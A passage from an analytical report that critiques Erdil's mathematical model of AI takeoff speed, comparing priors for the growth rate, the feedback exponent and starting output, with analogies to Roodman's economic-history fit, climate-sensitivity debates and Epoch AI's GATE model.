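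Because spending is growing this fast, r also depends on which year's spending is used. Gartner's infrastructure figure for 2025 is $976 billion, and pairing it with the same growth in software revenue gives an r of 1.9 (own calculation). A modeller who thinks research takes two or three years to reach the market would use an even earlier year, when investment was much smaller, and would get a higher r.

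Adding more spending to the total also risks counting the same money more than once, because companies in the industry buy from and invest in one another. According to Cape Fear Advisors, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. Amazon and Google sell computing to Anthropic and are among its largest shareholders, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Adding together the cloud companies' capital spending, the AI companies' costs and the investments that paid for those costs could count the same chip three times.

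Losses are no better as a measure of research effort. In *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, Nolan (2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that is a non-cash charge caused by the company's rise in value. Anthropic's operating loss for the half-year was $693 million.

The table compares the calibrations and shows where each value of r falls in Erdil's log-normal prior. All values of r and percentiles were calculated for this report, with B = 0.5.

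| Revenue growth over a year | Investment, f | r | Percentile of Erdil's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion (Erdil, 2021 to 2022) | $100 billion (Erdil, 2021) | 3.2 | 52nd |
| $170 billion (Gartner, AI software, 2025 to 2026) | $730 billion (capital spending of four firms, 2026) | 3.1 | 51st |
| $100 billion (round figure) | $725 billion (capital spending, rounded) | 1.8 | 32nd |
| $170 billion (Gartner, AI software) | $1,432 billion (Gartner, AI infrastructure, 2026) | 1.1 | 18th |
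| $170 billion (Gartner, AI software) | $183 billion (a quarter of capital spending) | 25 | 97th |
| $4.2 billion (Anthropic, 2024 to 2025) | $11.1 billion (Anthropic's operating costs in 2025, without a legal settlement) | 39 | 99th |

The calibrations based on industry totals fall well inside the 2022 prior. The calibration that counts only a quarter of capital spending gives a value above the prior's 90% range, which ends at about 18. Anthropic's figures give an even higher value because the company's growth depends on research and chip-making that other firms pay for, and its own costs are a small part of the total. Erdil's reply to Gwern gives the same reason. Some of Anthropic's own costs also go to serving customers, and excluding them would raise r further.

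A forecaster who adopted Erdil's prior in 2022 would therefore have had no reason to abandon it by late 2026. This only weakly supports the prior, because most of the choices in the table are defensible and they give values of r that differ by a factor of more than twenty. It supports the law itself even less. If r had stayed constant, Erdil's figures and the second row would together imply that B is 0.43, but replacing Gartner's growth figure with the round $100 billion would lower B to 0.16 (own calculations).

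### Is a factor of three wide enough?

Because r depends on f to the power 1.5, a 2.1-fold error in investment would change r by the prior's full factor of three, even if revenue growth, B and the law were all exactly right (own calculation). The estimates of 2021 investment in Erdil's sources ranged from about $1 billion to $77.5 billion, depending on what each included.

A modeller could instead derive the width from the errors in investment and revenue growth. Suppose these errors are independent, and one standard deviation is a factor of 3 for investment and 2 for revenue growth. Combining their logarithms gives a factor of 6 for r. With B = 0.5 and x(0) = 1, the median takeoff time stays at eight months, but the 90% range widens from 40 days to 4 years, to 13 days to nearly 13 years (own calculations).

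Revenue may not be a fair measure of x. Companies use AI in products they don't charge for separately, and competition can push prices down while the systems improve. A bigger worry is that a growth rate measured in an industry run by people may not apply to AGI at all. An AGI might do research far faster than people do. But building factories and running experiments might still take about as long as before, in which case r would hardly change or could even fall.

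When a commenter objected that adding processors does not speed up a program without limit, Erdil agreed, but replied that his r was only one to two orders of magnitude above the 0.05 he derived from Roodman's fit to economic history. This suggested to him that the estimate already included real obstacles to speed. That may be true, but the obstacles in revenue data from 2021 include slow customers and scarce engineers, which might not be the ones that would hold back an AGI.

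His prior gives a chance of only about 1 in 10,000 that r is below 0.05, which would mean that AGI improves more slowly than human civilisation has. With the factor of 6, the chance is about 1 in 90 (own calculations). The first figure is hard to justify because nobody has observed this rate, and it is extrapolated a thousandfold from two years of market estimates.

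## The feedback exponent and priors that reach zero

The feedback exponent B determines whether output in the growth equation blows up. Erdil's prior keeps B well above zero, so output blows up in almost all of his simulated takeoffs. A wider prior, or a prior on a different quantity, can leave a substantial probability that output never blows up.

### Growth above, at and below zero

In the equation dx/dt = r x^(1+B), output x becomes infinite at a finite date if B is positive and grows exponentially if B is zero. If B is negative, the solution x(t) = (x(0)^(−B) − B r t)^(−1/B) still holds, but the bracket grows with time and its exponent is positive, so x grows roughly as a power of t and stays finite. With B = −0.5, r = 3 and x(0) = 1, output is (1 + 1.5t)^2, which reaches 256 after ten years.

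The time that output takes to grow by a factor M is

t = x(0)^(−B) (1 − M^(−B)) / (B r)

or ln M / r when B is zero. The table compares the time to thousandfold growth with the time to blow-up, for r = 3 and x(0) = 1 (own calculations).

| B | Thousandfold growth | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.7 months | 8 months |
| 0.1 | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 0 | 2.3 years | never |
| −0.1 | 3.3 years | never |
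| −0.5 | 20 years | never |

The blow-up time becomes infinite when B reaches zero, but the time to thousandfold growth changes gradually, so an economy can grow quickly without a blow-up. In this example, an economy with B = −0.1 never reaches a singularity but grows a thousandfold in little more than three years.

A positive B also doesn't guarantee a blow-up if part of what people build wears out. Suppose 30% of x decays each year, with B = 0.5 and r = 3. Growth then outpaces decay only if x(0) is above 0.01, the level at which r x^B equals 0.3 (own calculation). If x(0) is below that, x shrinks towards zero. Erdil's equation has no decay term, but the model he took his value of B from has one.

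### Roodman's fit to economic history

Roodman estimated B from the long history of gross world product, Y, with the equation

dY = (s Y^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

Here s corresponds to Erdil's r. The constant δ is a rate of depreciation, or of appreciation if it is positive. The last term adds a random shock at every instant, and σ sets the size of the shocks. Because of them, the same starting point can lead to many histories. Roodman gives the example of one history in which people invent the wheel a thousand years early and another in which they never do.

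He built the data by multiplying estimates of world population by estimates of income per person. He then used maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make each observation as probable as possible given the one before it. The oldest observations got about a third of the weight of modern ones.

In his preferred version, which starts in 10,000 BCE and uses one observation per decade after 1950, B is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. Using annual data after 1950 lowers it to 0.43. When he added three rough estimates from before 10,000 BCE, he got 0.52 with annual data and 0.63 with one observation per decade. B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62 when he assumed the ancient figures were all too high or all too low, by a factor of up to about 2.7 for the oldest.

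The result is stable but based on little data. Roodman assumed an income of $400 a year per person in 10,000 BCE. For dates before 1500 without an income estimate, he assumed that income had moved in proportion to population on a logarithmic scale, so the series mainly reflects population for most of the 12,000 years.

The estimate of B depends more on the choice of series than on the choice of sample. Roodman's fits give 1.7 for world income per person and 0.95 for French income per person, a stand-in for the most advanced economies, though he considers the model less suitable for these series. The economist Michael Kremer had earlier obtained 1.22 for world population with a different statistical method. Because B has no units, Erdil hopes that it carries over from human civilisation to AI. That looks optimistic if B differs this much between measures of the same civilisation.

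Starting from the economy of 2019, Roodman's preferred fit puts the median blow-up in 2047, with a standard error of eight years, and the chance of no blow-up at about 10^(−69). That probability is valid only if the equation and fitted parameters are exactly right, and the data give some reason to doubt them. During the industrial revolution, growth was faster than the model predicted. Since 1960, each observation has fallen lower in its predicted range than the one before, because growth has not accelerated as predicted. If B were near or below zero, we would expect the economy to grow larger without growing faster.

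Roodman also links B to research. In a larger model with several inputs, he uses a number φ for the effect of past technology on new research. A negative φ means that each advance makes the next one harder. Under some simplifying assumptions,

φ ≈ 2B − 1/(2B)

so B = 0.5 corresponds to φ = 0, where past advances neither help nor hinder. But he also adapts a well-known study of American research productivity between 1930 and 2015, and gets a φ of about −3. Putting −3 into the formula gives a B of only 0.15 (own calculation). Erdil's prior puts the chance of a value that low at about one in 4,000. Eighty-five years of one country's research are not obviously a worse guide to AI than 12,000 years of mostly agricultural growth, so this is a reason to want a wider prior.

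### Widening Erdil's prior

In his essay for Metaculus, Erdil rounds Roodman's estimate to 0.5 and gives B a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.1, about twice Roodman's standard error. He says a B above 1 is difficult to defend because the singularity has not happened yet. In his example, an economy growing by 0.1% a year in 1 CE would reach the singularity around the year 1000 if B were 1. He offers no similar argument against low values, and he doesn't explain the width of the prior.

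Zero is five standard deviations below the mean, so the choice between a normal and a log-normal prior matters little at this width. It matters more with a standard deviation of 0.25. The table compares Erdil's prior with this wider normal and with a log-normal that has the same median and a log standard deviation of 0.5. All three use r = 3 and x(0) = 1, so the takeoff time is 1/(3B) and its median is eight months (own calculations).

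| Prior for B | Never | Finite, but over 10 years | Over 2 years, or never | 90% range of takeoff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 0.5 ± 0.1 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 800,000 | 0.04% | 6 to 12 months |
| Normal, 0.5 ± 0.25 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 9.1% | 4.4 months to 3.8 years |
| Log-normal, median 0.5 | 0 | 1 in 33 million | 1.4% | 3.5 months to 1.5 years |

The two wide priors are similar around their centre but differ at small values. The middle 68% of the normal runs from 0.25 to 0.75, and that of the log-normal from 0.30 to 0.82. A takeoff of more than ten years needs a B below 1/30, which is a fifteenth of the median. A value that small is extremely unlikely under the log-normal, but under the normal it is slightly less than two standard deviations below the mean.

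These figures hold r at 3, which understates the effect of B, because a lower B also lowers Erdil's extrapolated r. Recalculating r from Erdil's revenue and investment figures for each value of B reduces it to 0.28 at B = 0.15 and raises the takeoff time from 2.2 years to 23. The chance that takeoff takes more than ten years or never happens then rises from 3% to 13% under the wide normal prior, and from almost nothing to 5% under the log-normal. With Erdil's own prior it is still only about 0.25% (own calculations). The log-normal still gives less weight to slow takeoffs, but the relative gap is much smaller than in the table.

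### Negative takeoff times

A simulation that applies t = x(0)^(−B) / (B r) to every draw returns a negative time whenever B is negative. With B = −0.1, r = 3 and x(0) = 1, it returns −3.3 years, which is 3.3 years before AGI arrives. The bracket in the solution is zero on that date, but its power is positive when B is negative, so output is zero rather than infinite. Output grows from then on but never becomes infinite in finite time.

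A negative B is a meaningful value, unlike a negative rate r, which would be an error in the prior. The modeller should therefore keep the draw and record its takeoff time as infinite, which places it after the longest finite time. For the wide normal prior, counting the negative draws among the fastest takeoffs lowers the 95th percentile from 3.8 years to 2.4. Deleting them is hardly better, giving 2.5 years, because it amounts to assuming that B is positive (own calculations).

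### Why the tail is so long

Even among the draws that do blow up, a prior that reaches zero produces some extremely long waits. When B is close to zero, x(0)^(−B) is close to 1 and the takeoff time is about 1/(rB). The wait is then longer than t if B lies between 0 and 1/(rt). For large t this interval is very short, and the prior density π(B) is almost constant across it. The probability is therefore the density at zero multiplied by the length of the interval:

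P(takeoff time is finite but longer than t) ≈ π(0) / (r t)

The normal prior with standard deviation 0.25 has a density of 0.216 at zero, so with r = 3 the probability is about 0.072/t, with t in years. The formula gives 0.7% for ten years, close to the exact 0.8%, and still gives 0.07% for a hundred years. It does not include the starting output x(0), so a larger economy at the time of AGI would not shorten this tail.

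The mean takeoff time is infinite, even if the modeller counts only positive values of B. To calculate the mean, one multiplies each possible time by its density and integrates:

∫ π(B) / (r B) dB

Near zero, π(B) is about π(0), and the integral of 1/B from a small ε upwards contains the term ln(1/ε), which grows without limit as ε shrinks. In the example, values of B between 0.001 and 0.01 add about two months to the mean, and every tenfold range below that adds about two more (own calculation).

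A simulation of 10,000 draws will still give a finite average, but that average depends heavily on luck. The longest finite time drawn is typically about a thousand years, which alone adds more than a month to the average (own calculation). The median and other percentiles do not have this problem.

An infinite mean matters less for a forecast than how much probability lies beyond ten or thirty years, which depends on the height of the density near zero. Even Erdil's narrow prior has an infinite mean, since a normal density is never exactly zero. With that prior, however, each further factor of ten in B adds only about six minutes (own calculation), and the times involved soon exceed the age of the universe.

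Priors whose density falls to zero at B = 0 give the takeoff time a shorter tail. If the density falls in proportion to B^k as B approaches zero, the chance of a takeoff time longer than t falls as 1/t^(k+1), and the mean is finite for any k above zero. A gamma prior with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25 has k = 3 and gives about one chance in 6,000 of more than ten years. The log-normal density falls faster than any power of B. With r and x(0) fixed as before, its mean takeoff time is about nine months (own calculations). Cutting a normal prior off at zero doesn't make the mean finite, because the density just above zero is still positive.

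### A log-normal prior on λ/β

Many models of AI research do not start from B. They describe software progress by

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

where A is the quality of AI software and E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures the returns to adding researchers, so doubling E multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as software improves. When research effort grows at a steady rate, software doubles λ/β times for every doubling of cumulative effort. This ratio is called the returns to research, and many sources write it as r, a letter kept here for the rate parameter.

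If AI does all the research, effective labour is proportional to software quality. Replacing E with a constant times A gives a growth equation of the familiar form, with A raised to the power 1 + λ − β. The feedback exponent is therefore

B = λ − β = β(λ/β − 1)

B is zero when λ/β is 1. Above 1, better software increases research effort faster than ideas get harder to find, and growth accelerates to a blow-up. Below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the added effort, and growth slows. The B in this equation covers only software, while Erdil's covers all resources used to improve AI, so the two need not be equal.

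Because λ and β are both positive, a log-normal prior on their ratio is reasonable. This prior excludes negative ratios but allows ratios between 0 and 1, so it allows for the possibility that no blow-up occurs. A log-normal prior on B gives no probability to λ/β at or below 1. A modeller who reports "a log-normal prior for the feedback" could mean a prior on the ratio or on B, and the two can lead to very different forecasts.

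Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, work through an example of the first kind. They replace smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random times. Each one multiplies software quality by some factor, and the average rate at which improvements arrive is proportional to A^B. They prove that a blow-up is certain if λ/β is above 1 and impossible otherwise, whatever the sizes of the improvements. In this model, chance affects the date of the blow-up but not whether it happens. (It does depend on software improving research without delay, since any fixed lag removes the blow-up.)

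They also prove that if the density of B is continuous and positive at zero, the takeoff time has a 1/t tail and an infinite mean, even when one counts only the cases with a blow-up. For large t,

P(takeoff time > t, given B > 0) ≈ π(0) / (g t P(B > 0))

where g is the initial growth rate of the logarithm of A. Apart from the division by P(B > 0), this is the formula derived above, with g in place of r. The random arrivals do not change the constant, because a takeoff with B close to zero takes a great many improvements, and their random delays average out.

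As an illustration, Li and colleagues fit a log-normal prior to a published 90% interval for λ/β of 0.727 to 2.094. They set β to 1.01 and choose an initial growth rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months. The prior then puts 74% of its probability above the threshold. If a blow-up happens, the median wait is 17.3 months, but 15% of waits exceed five years and 7.4% exceed ten. They calculate these waits with the smooth equation, counting from the moment AI does all the research.

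The long waits come from uncertainty about λ/β, not from the random arrival of ideas. If λ/β is fixed at its central value of 1.386 and each improvement doubles software quality, 90% of the blow-ups happen between 9.7 and 31.9 months. If each improvement is only 1%, the range narrows to 15.5 to 17.9 months.

The figures of 17.3 months and 7.4% leave out the 26% of cases without a blow-up. Counting these as infinite waits raises the median to about 27 months and the chance of no blow-up within ten years to 31%. A log-normal prior placed directly on B, with the same median of 0.24 and a factor of error of 2, would make that chance 1.7% (own calculations), a nearly twentyfold difference.

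Much of this disagreement is about the last part of the curve. At λ/β = 1, software that doubles every 4.5 months improves a thousandfold in about 45 months. Every draw above the threshold reaches a thousandfold improvement sooner, including the 7.4% that take more than ten years to blow up (own calculation). The tail of long blow-up times therefore matters little to someone who wants to know when AI will be a thousand times better. This assumes that the starting growth rate is right and that λ and β stay constant throughout the thousandfold improvement.

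Li and colleagues say their numbers confirm the calculation but not the prior or the interval behind it. The interval also implies much less certainty about B than Erdil has. It corresponds to values of B from about −0.28 to 1.10, a range four times as wide as the 90% range of his prior (own calculation).

### The same problem in climate science

Climate scientists have argued over a very similar formula. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, wanted to explain why published estimates have a long tail of values far above the standard range of 2 to 4.5 °C, a question that RealClimate's *The certainty of uncertainty* (2007) introduced to general readers on the day the paper appeared. Their starting point was

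ΔT = ΔT₀ / (1 − f)

where ΔT₀, about 1.2 °C, is the warming without feedbacks. The feedback factor f measures how strongly warming causes changes that lead to more warming, such as the loss of reflective ice. The quantity 1 − f corresponds to B in the takeoff formula, because the result is inversely proportional to it. If f reached 1, the formula would give infinite warming.

Roe and Baker put a normal distribution on f, for example with mean 0.65 and standard deviation 0.13. The mean gives a warming of 3.4 °C, and the 95% range of f, from 0.40 to 0.90, gives 2 to 12.6 °C (own calculations). The symmetric uncertainty about f becomes a very lopsided uncertainty about warming because a small error in f changes the warming in proportion to 1/(1 − f)², which grows as f approaches 1. In the takeoff formula, a small error in B changes the time in proportion to 1/B², if x(0) is 1.

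They called the shape of the distribution an inevitable result of strong feedbacks and claimed that better knowledge of f would hardly narrow the uncertainty about warming. They acknowledged that the extreme tail comes from choosing a normal distribution, but held that the probabilities just above the standard range barely depend on that choice.

Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009), in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable*, accepted that feedbacks magnify uncertainty but rejected Roe and Baker's claim that better knowledge of feedbacks would do little to reduce it. Roe and Baker had measured the uncertainty in f by its standard deviation, but the uncertainty in warming by the probability of a value between 4.5 and 8 °C. That probability stays between 18% and 20% as the standard deviation of f rises from 0.10 to 0.20. Hannart and colleagues showed that, in any subject, the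 probability of a fixed interval near the centre of a distribution first rises, then levels off and finally falls as the distribution widens.

By an ordinary measure of spread, such as the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, uncertainty in warming falls at least roughly in proportion to uncertainty in f. The same is true of takeoff times. Reducing the standard deviation of B from 0.25 to 0.1 shrinks that distance from about six months to about two (own calculation). Evidence that narrows B is therefore useful, even though the mean takeoff time stays infinite.

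Roe and Baker's model excludes values of f above 1, which implicitly cuts off the normal distribution there. The density just below 1 is still positive, so the warming has neither a finite mean nor a finite variance. Hannart and colleagues found this inconvenient and suggested log-normal, gamma or beta distributions for 1 − f, which can give a finite mean and variance. With the mean and standard deviation given above, the normal distribution gives a 3.5% probability of a finite warming of more than 10 °C, while a log-normal distribution for 1 − f gives only 0.3% (own calculations).

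Convenience is a weak reason for moving that much probability, but climate scientists have a better reason to exclude the threshold itself. Roe and Baker describe an f of 1 or more as an "unphysical, catastrophic runaway feedback", and researchers can also use observations and reconstructions of past temperatures to estimate sensitivity. In takeoff models, the excluded values are physically possible. A B at or below zero describes steady or slowing growth, as in the world economy since 1960, and there are no records of past takeoffs that could rule it out. A modeller who puts a log-normal prior on B therefore needs a separate argument that the feedback is strong enough for a blow-up.

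## Starting output and the share devoted to AI

The remaining input to the takeoff formula is the starting output x(0). In his essay for Metaculus, Erdil writes it as a product:

x(0) = q × P

Here P is the size of the world economy at deployment relative to 2022, and q is the share of it that goes into improving AI. Their log-normal priors are:

- ln P is normal with mean 4.5 and standard deviation 2.5
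- ln q is normal with mean −2.7 and standard deviation ln 3, about 1.1

Erdil draws starting output and the share devoted to AI independently, so ln x(0) is also normal, with mean 4.5 − 2.7 = 1.8 and standard deviation √(2.5² + 1.1²) ≈ 2.7. The median of x(0) is about 6, and its 90% range is 0.07 to 540 (own calculations).

### The size of the economy

The median of P is e^4.5, or about 90, so this prior gives a 50% chance that the world economy will be more than about 90 times its 2022 size when AGI arrives. The 90% range for P runs from about 1.5 to 5,500. Measured in doublings from 2022, the prior has a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 3.6.

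The dates implied by these numbers depend on how the economy is assumed to grow. At a steady 3% a year, it would take 13 years to reach the bottom of the range, about 150 to reach the median and about 290 to reach the top. But if growth accelerated as in Roodman's fit to economic history, which has a median blow-up date of 2047, output would reach 90 times its 2019 level around 2045 (own calculations).

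Erdil's essay describes a much smaller economy than his prior implies. He thinks people could devote at most 10% to 20% of output to AI, so his eight-month estimate, which requires x(0) = 1, applies to a world that has first grown by "two to three doublings". He places that world between 2060 and 2080. Two to three doublings put P between 4 and 8, but his prior gives that range a probability of only 6% and puts 83% above it (own calculations).

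Erdil does not derive the figure of 4.5. His reported takeoff-time percentiles can be reproduced only if P is a multiple of world output at the time he wrote. If P were in trillions of dollars, the median x(0) would be about 0.06 and the takeoff time at the central values would be 2.7 years (own calculation), but he reports a median of about three months.

His other winning essay in the same contest, *Phase transitions and AGI*, gives a separate reason to expect a lot of growth before AGI, though he doesn't cite it in the takeoff essay. He divides economic history into phases and finds that world product doubled about ten times in each, give or take a factor of 2. According to Metaculus' summary, his preferred model has a median of about ten doublings left before growth speeds up again. That would make P about 1,000, the 83rd percentile of his prior (own calculation). He warns that the sample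 of phases is small.

Other forecasters expect far less growth. The Metaculus question *What will be the real world GDP on the year AGI is deployed* (2020) covers almost exactly the same quantity as P. In October 2025 the median of 52 forecasters was about $166 trillion, or 1.7 times the output of 2022. The version of the question that lists Barnett as its author also shows quartiles of $120 trillion and $410 trillion, and a 2.9% chance of more than $100,000 trillion, about a thousand times the output of 2022. Erdil's lower quartile is 17 times the output of 2022, about four times the community's upper quartile, and he gives thousandfold growth a 17% chance (own calculations). Replacing his prior on P with the community forecast of 2022 roughly tripled his takeoff times.

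### Why the share has a ceiling

The prior for q, the share devoted to AI, has a median of 6.7% and a factor of error of 3. Its 68% range runs from 2.2% to 20%, and its 90% range from 1.1% to 41%. In 16% of the draws the share exceeds 20%, the most Erdil considers practical, and in 0.7% it exceeds 100%, which is impossible (own calculations).

He gives the same reason for the ceiling as for doubting x(0) = 1. Heavy spending would drive up the prices of what AI research needs, and more money can't remove the shortages in the short run. The share q therefore has to be a share of real resources, since spending 40% of world output on AI could buy only what 15% would have bought at the old prices.

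Erdil doesn't model this effect, but Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) includes a formula for it. GATE is a simulation model of how investment in AI, automation and the world economy affect each other. Suppose buyers want to add computing power equal to u times the existing stock within a fixed adjustment period. Rearranging the model's cost equation, they pay the following multiple of the ordinary price:

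((1 + u)^χ − 1) / (χ u)

The exponent χ sets how steeply costs rise. Its default is 4, and users can set it between 3 and 5. At χ = 4, expanding the stock by a tenth costs 16% more than the ordinary price, and doubling it costs 3.75 times the ordinary price. A buyer who is already doubling the stock and then spends ten times as much gets only 2.5 times as much new computing power (own calculations). The exact numbers are uncertain because GATE's developers chose the exponent from general evidence about chip supply, such as the roughly two years it takes to build a chip factory.

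A modeller can enforce a ceiling with a bounded prior. The table compares Erdil's log-normal with three alternatives. The logit-normal has the same median and a standard deviation of ln 3 on the log-odds scale. The scaled version applies the same method to q as a fraction of 20%. The takeoff times use P = 90, B = 0.5 and r = 3, so they vary only with q (own calculations).

| Prior for q | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Chance of more than 20% | 90% range of takeoff time |
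|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal (Erdil) | 1.1% | 6.7% | 41% | 16% | 1.3 to 8.0 months |
| Logit-normal | 1.2% | 6.7% | 31% | 13% | 1.5 to 7.8 months |
| Log-normal, cut off at 20% | 1.0% | 5.4% | 17% | 0 | 2.1 to 8.4 months |
| Logit-normal, scaled to 20% | 1.5% | 6.7% | 15% | 0 | 2.2 to 6.8 months |

An ordinary logit-normal rules out shares above 100% but hardly affects implausibly high shares below that. Capping the share at 20% removes the fastest takeoffs, raising the short end of the range from 1.3 months to about two. Cutting off the log-normal also lowers its median, which lengthens the typical takeoff by 12%.

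This has little effect on the overall forecast, because P adds about five times as much variance to ln x(0) as q does. How close people would come to the ceiling matters as much as the shape of the prior. If people always spent 15% of output, the takeoff in this example would last 2.2 months, compared with 3.3 months at the median share (own calculations).

### How much starting output matters

Because the takeoff time is proportional to x(0)^(−B), raising x(0) by 1% shortens it by about B%, an elasticity of −B. If B = 0.5, a tenfold increase in the share devoted to AI divides the takeoff time by √10, or about 3.2, compared with about 2.5 if B = 0.4 and 4.0 if B = 0.6. Each doubling of world output divides the time by √2, or about 1.4, if B = 0.5.

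The takeoff time is less sensitive to x(0) than to r, but x(0) contributes more uncertainty because its prior is so wide. At B = 0.5, the prior on x(0) has a log standard deviation of 2.7, which contributes a log standard deviation of 1.4 to the takeoff time, compared with 1.1 from r.

Starting output P and the share q devoted to AI enter as a product, so a larger P can offset a smaller q. Erdil notes that AGI will probably arrive after some further growth, which shortens the takeoff, and that people probably won't devote all output to AI, which lengthens the takeoff. He thought the two effects might roughly cancel, particularly if AGI comes early, and that an estimate of eight months to a year could then be quite accurate. With a share of 6.7%, they cancel when P is 15, or almost four doublings. At his median P of 90, the growth effect is larger and the takeoff time falls to 3.3 months.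 At the community's median of 1.7, the growth effect is much smaller and the takeoff takes two years (own calculations).

A large P also weakens Erdil's argument against the fastest takeoffs. With B = 0.5 and r = 3, a one-month takeoff requires x(0) = 64. If the share of output devoted to AI is at its 20% ceiling, the economy must be 320 times as large as in 2022. Erdil made the argument only for an AGI that arrives while x(0) is still fairly small, but his prior gives a 19% chance that x(0) exceeds 64 (own calculations).

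### Choosing investment inside the model

In GATE, the share devoted to AI has no prior of its own. The model has an imaginary planner who divides output at each moment so as to maximise the welfare of a typical household over time, with future welfare discounted by 5% a year in the default settings. The planner has to satisfy

consumption + AI hardware + hardware research + software research + other capital ≤ output

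The quantity closest to q is the sum of the three AI terms divided by output. This share cannot exceed 100%, and it changes as AI improves. The uncertainty is instead in other inputs, such as how steeply hardware costs rise and how much computing power full automation requires.

Another input is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. A household that expects to be ten times richer in a decade would gain little from consuming even more then, so it has less reason to save now. This reduces the incentive for heavy investment in a technology expected to produce explosive growth.

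The planner nevertheless invests heavily. In *GATE: Modeling the trajectory of AI and automation* (2025), Epoch AI says that investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time, and that most of it would come before AI produced much value. With the default settings, the model immediately assigns 20% of world output to AI, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report an initial share of 24% and an optimal investment of $25 trillion for 2025. They explain that workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year and that AI would capture much of this under full automation, so reaching full automation even slightly sooner is worth a great deal.

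Two further changes were meant to make the planner more cautious. Accounting for the fact that private companies capture only part of the benefit of their research hardly changed the initial investment. Then adding a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks lowered the share devoted to AI to about 15%. The four largest investors' actual capital spending in 2026 is about 0.6% of world output.

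Potlogea and Ho don't know which cause explains most of this gap. Investors might expect regulation or punitive taxes, doubt that robots will be ready, or follow one another, or the model could be wrong in ways that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho think the result is at least some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That inference seems weak, because the model misses actual investment by a wide margin and they can't explain why.

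GATE is more useful as a criticism of drawing q independently. In GATE, the share depends on how much investors expect to gain and how soon, so it is correlated with the arrival date of AGI and with how fast AI improves. Erdil's simulation omits these correlations. However, GATE can't replace his model, because it holds technology outside AI constant and so has no blow-up date. Its developers explain that letting AI improve this technology would often produce hyperbolic growth, and their method of optimising household welfare has difficulty with unlimited consumption.

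Its shares can still serve as illustrative inputs to Erdil's formula. If AGI arrived today, with B = 0.5 and r = 3, takeoff would last 16 months at a share of 24% and 21 months at 15%. At current capital spending's share of 0.6%, it would last nearly nine years (own calculations). The 16- and 21-month figures are probably too low even within the formula, because the planner chooses a share of spending, and rising prices would reduce what the money buys.

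Newer models usually fix at least part of the allocation in advance. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that a developer divides labour and computing power among research tasks to get the most research done, but leaves the division of computing power among all its roles in AI research to future work. On the baseline path in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), half of all AI computing power goes to capabilities research. Both choices avoid GATE's implausible investment levels, but they leave out how the share would respond to AI's progress.

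### Does a later AGI mean a faster takeoff?

Erdil concludes from his results that the later someone expects AGI, the faster they should expect takeoff to be, all else being equal. The argument has four premises:

1. The world economy keeps growing until AGI is deployed, so a later date means a larger P.
2. The share q does not depend on the date.
3. The rate parameter r and the feedback exponent B do not depend on it either.
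4. Takeoff time falls as x(0) rises.

If all four are true, the conclusion follows, but a delay of a few years has little effect. At 3% growth, a 20-year delay multiplies P by 1.8 and shortens an eight-month takeoff to six months. Halving the takeoff time would require a delay of almost half a century (own calculations). The effect looks large in Erdil's essay because the two versions of P he compares differ so much.

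The effect is also larger if the resource that matters is computing power, which grows much faster than the economy. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, computing power doubles every six months. At a given level of ability, the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of the computing power used for research, so quadrupling that computing power doubles the speed. On the baseline path, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses top human experts in every scientific field. If AI that automates coding arrived a year later and everything else stayed the same, the world would start with four times the computing power, and the interval would shrink to about 11 months (own calculation). This one-year delay has a larger effect than 20 years of ordinary economic growth does in Erdil's model.

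The premise about the share is doubtful, as GATE illustrates. Investment in AI has also risen several times faster than the world economy since 2021, so a share measured in one year is a poor guide to the next. If the share keeps rising, a later AGI would start with even more resources than Erdil's argument implies. But the share could also fall, because voters might object to the cost or the supply of chips and power might grow more slowly than the economy. If the share halves each time world output doubles, x(0) stays the same and a delay has no effect on takeoff.

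A constant r is harder to defend. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so if AGI arrives late, each further improvement may take more research effort. If r fell by 29% with each doubling of world output, this would exactly cancel the effect at B = 0.5 (own calculation). Calibrating r on AI revenue and investment gives almost the same value for 2022 and 2026, but the comparison covers only four years and depends heavily on which figures one uses.

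Measuring research effort in money raises a related problem. If the economy doubles because everyone becomes twice as productive, wages roughly double too, so a fixed share of output pays for the same number of researchers as before. This problem is less serious once AGI does the research, because the main expense is then computing power, which has become cheaper over time.

That a larger start shortens takeoff holds for many growth equations besides Erdil's. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a general formula for the time to blow-up. If f(x) is the speed of growth at level x, then

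t = ∫ dx / f(x), taken from x(0) to infinity

Starting at a higher level removes the first part of the integral, which is positive as long as f is. The size of this reduction depends on f, and some forms of growth never blow up. In Ord's example, speed is proportional to x log x, so growth is faster than any exponential but does not reach infinity in finite time from any starting level.

He also points to the generation time, his term for how long AI takes to build a better AI. Growth can't blow up unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. This is a serious problem for the fast end of Erdil's range. With P at 5,500 and a share of 6.7%, Erdil's formula gives a takeoff of 13 days (own calculation). If designing, training and testing a new system takes at least a month, no amount of starting output can produce a takeoff that fast.

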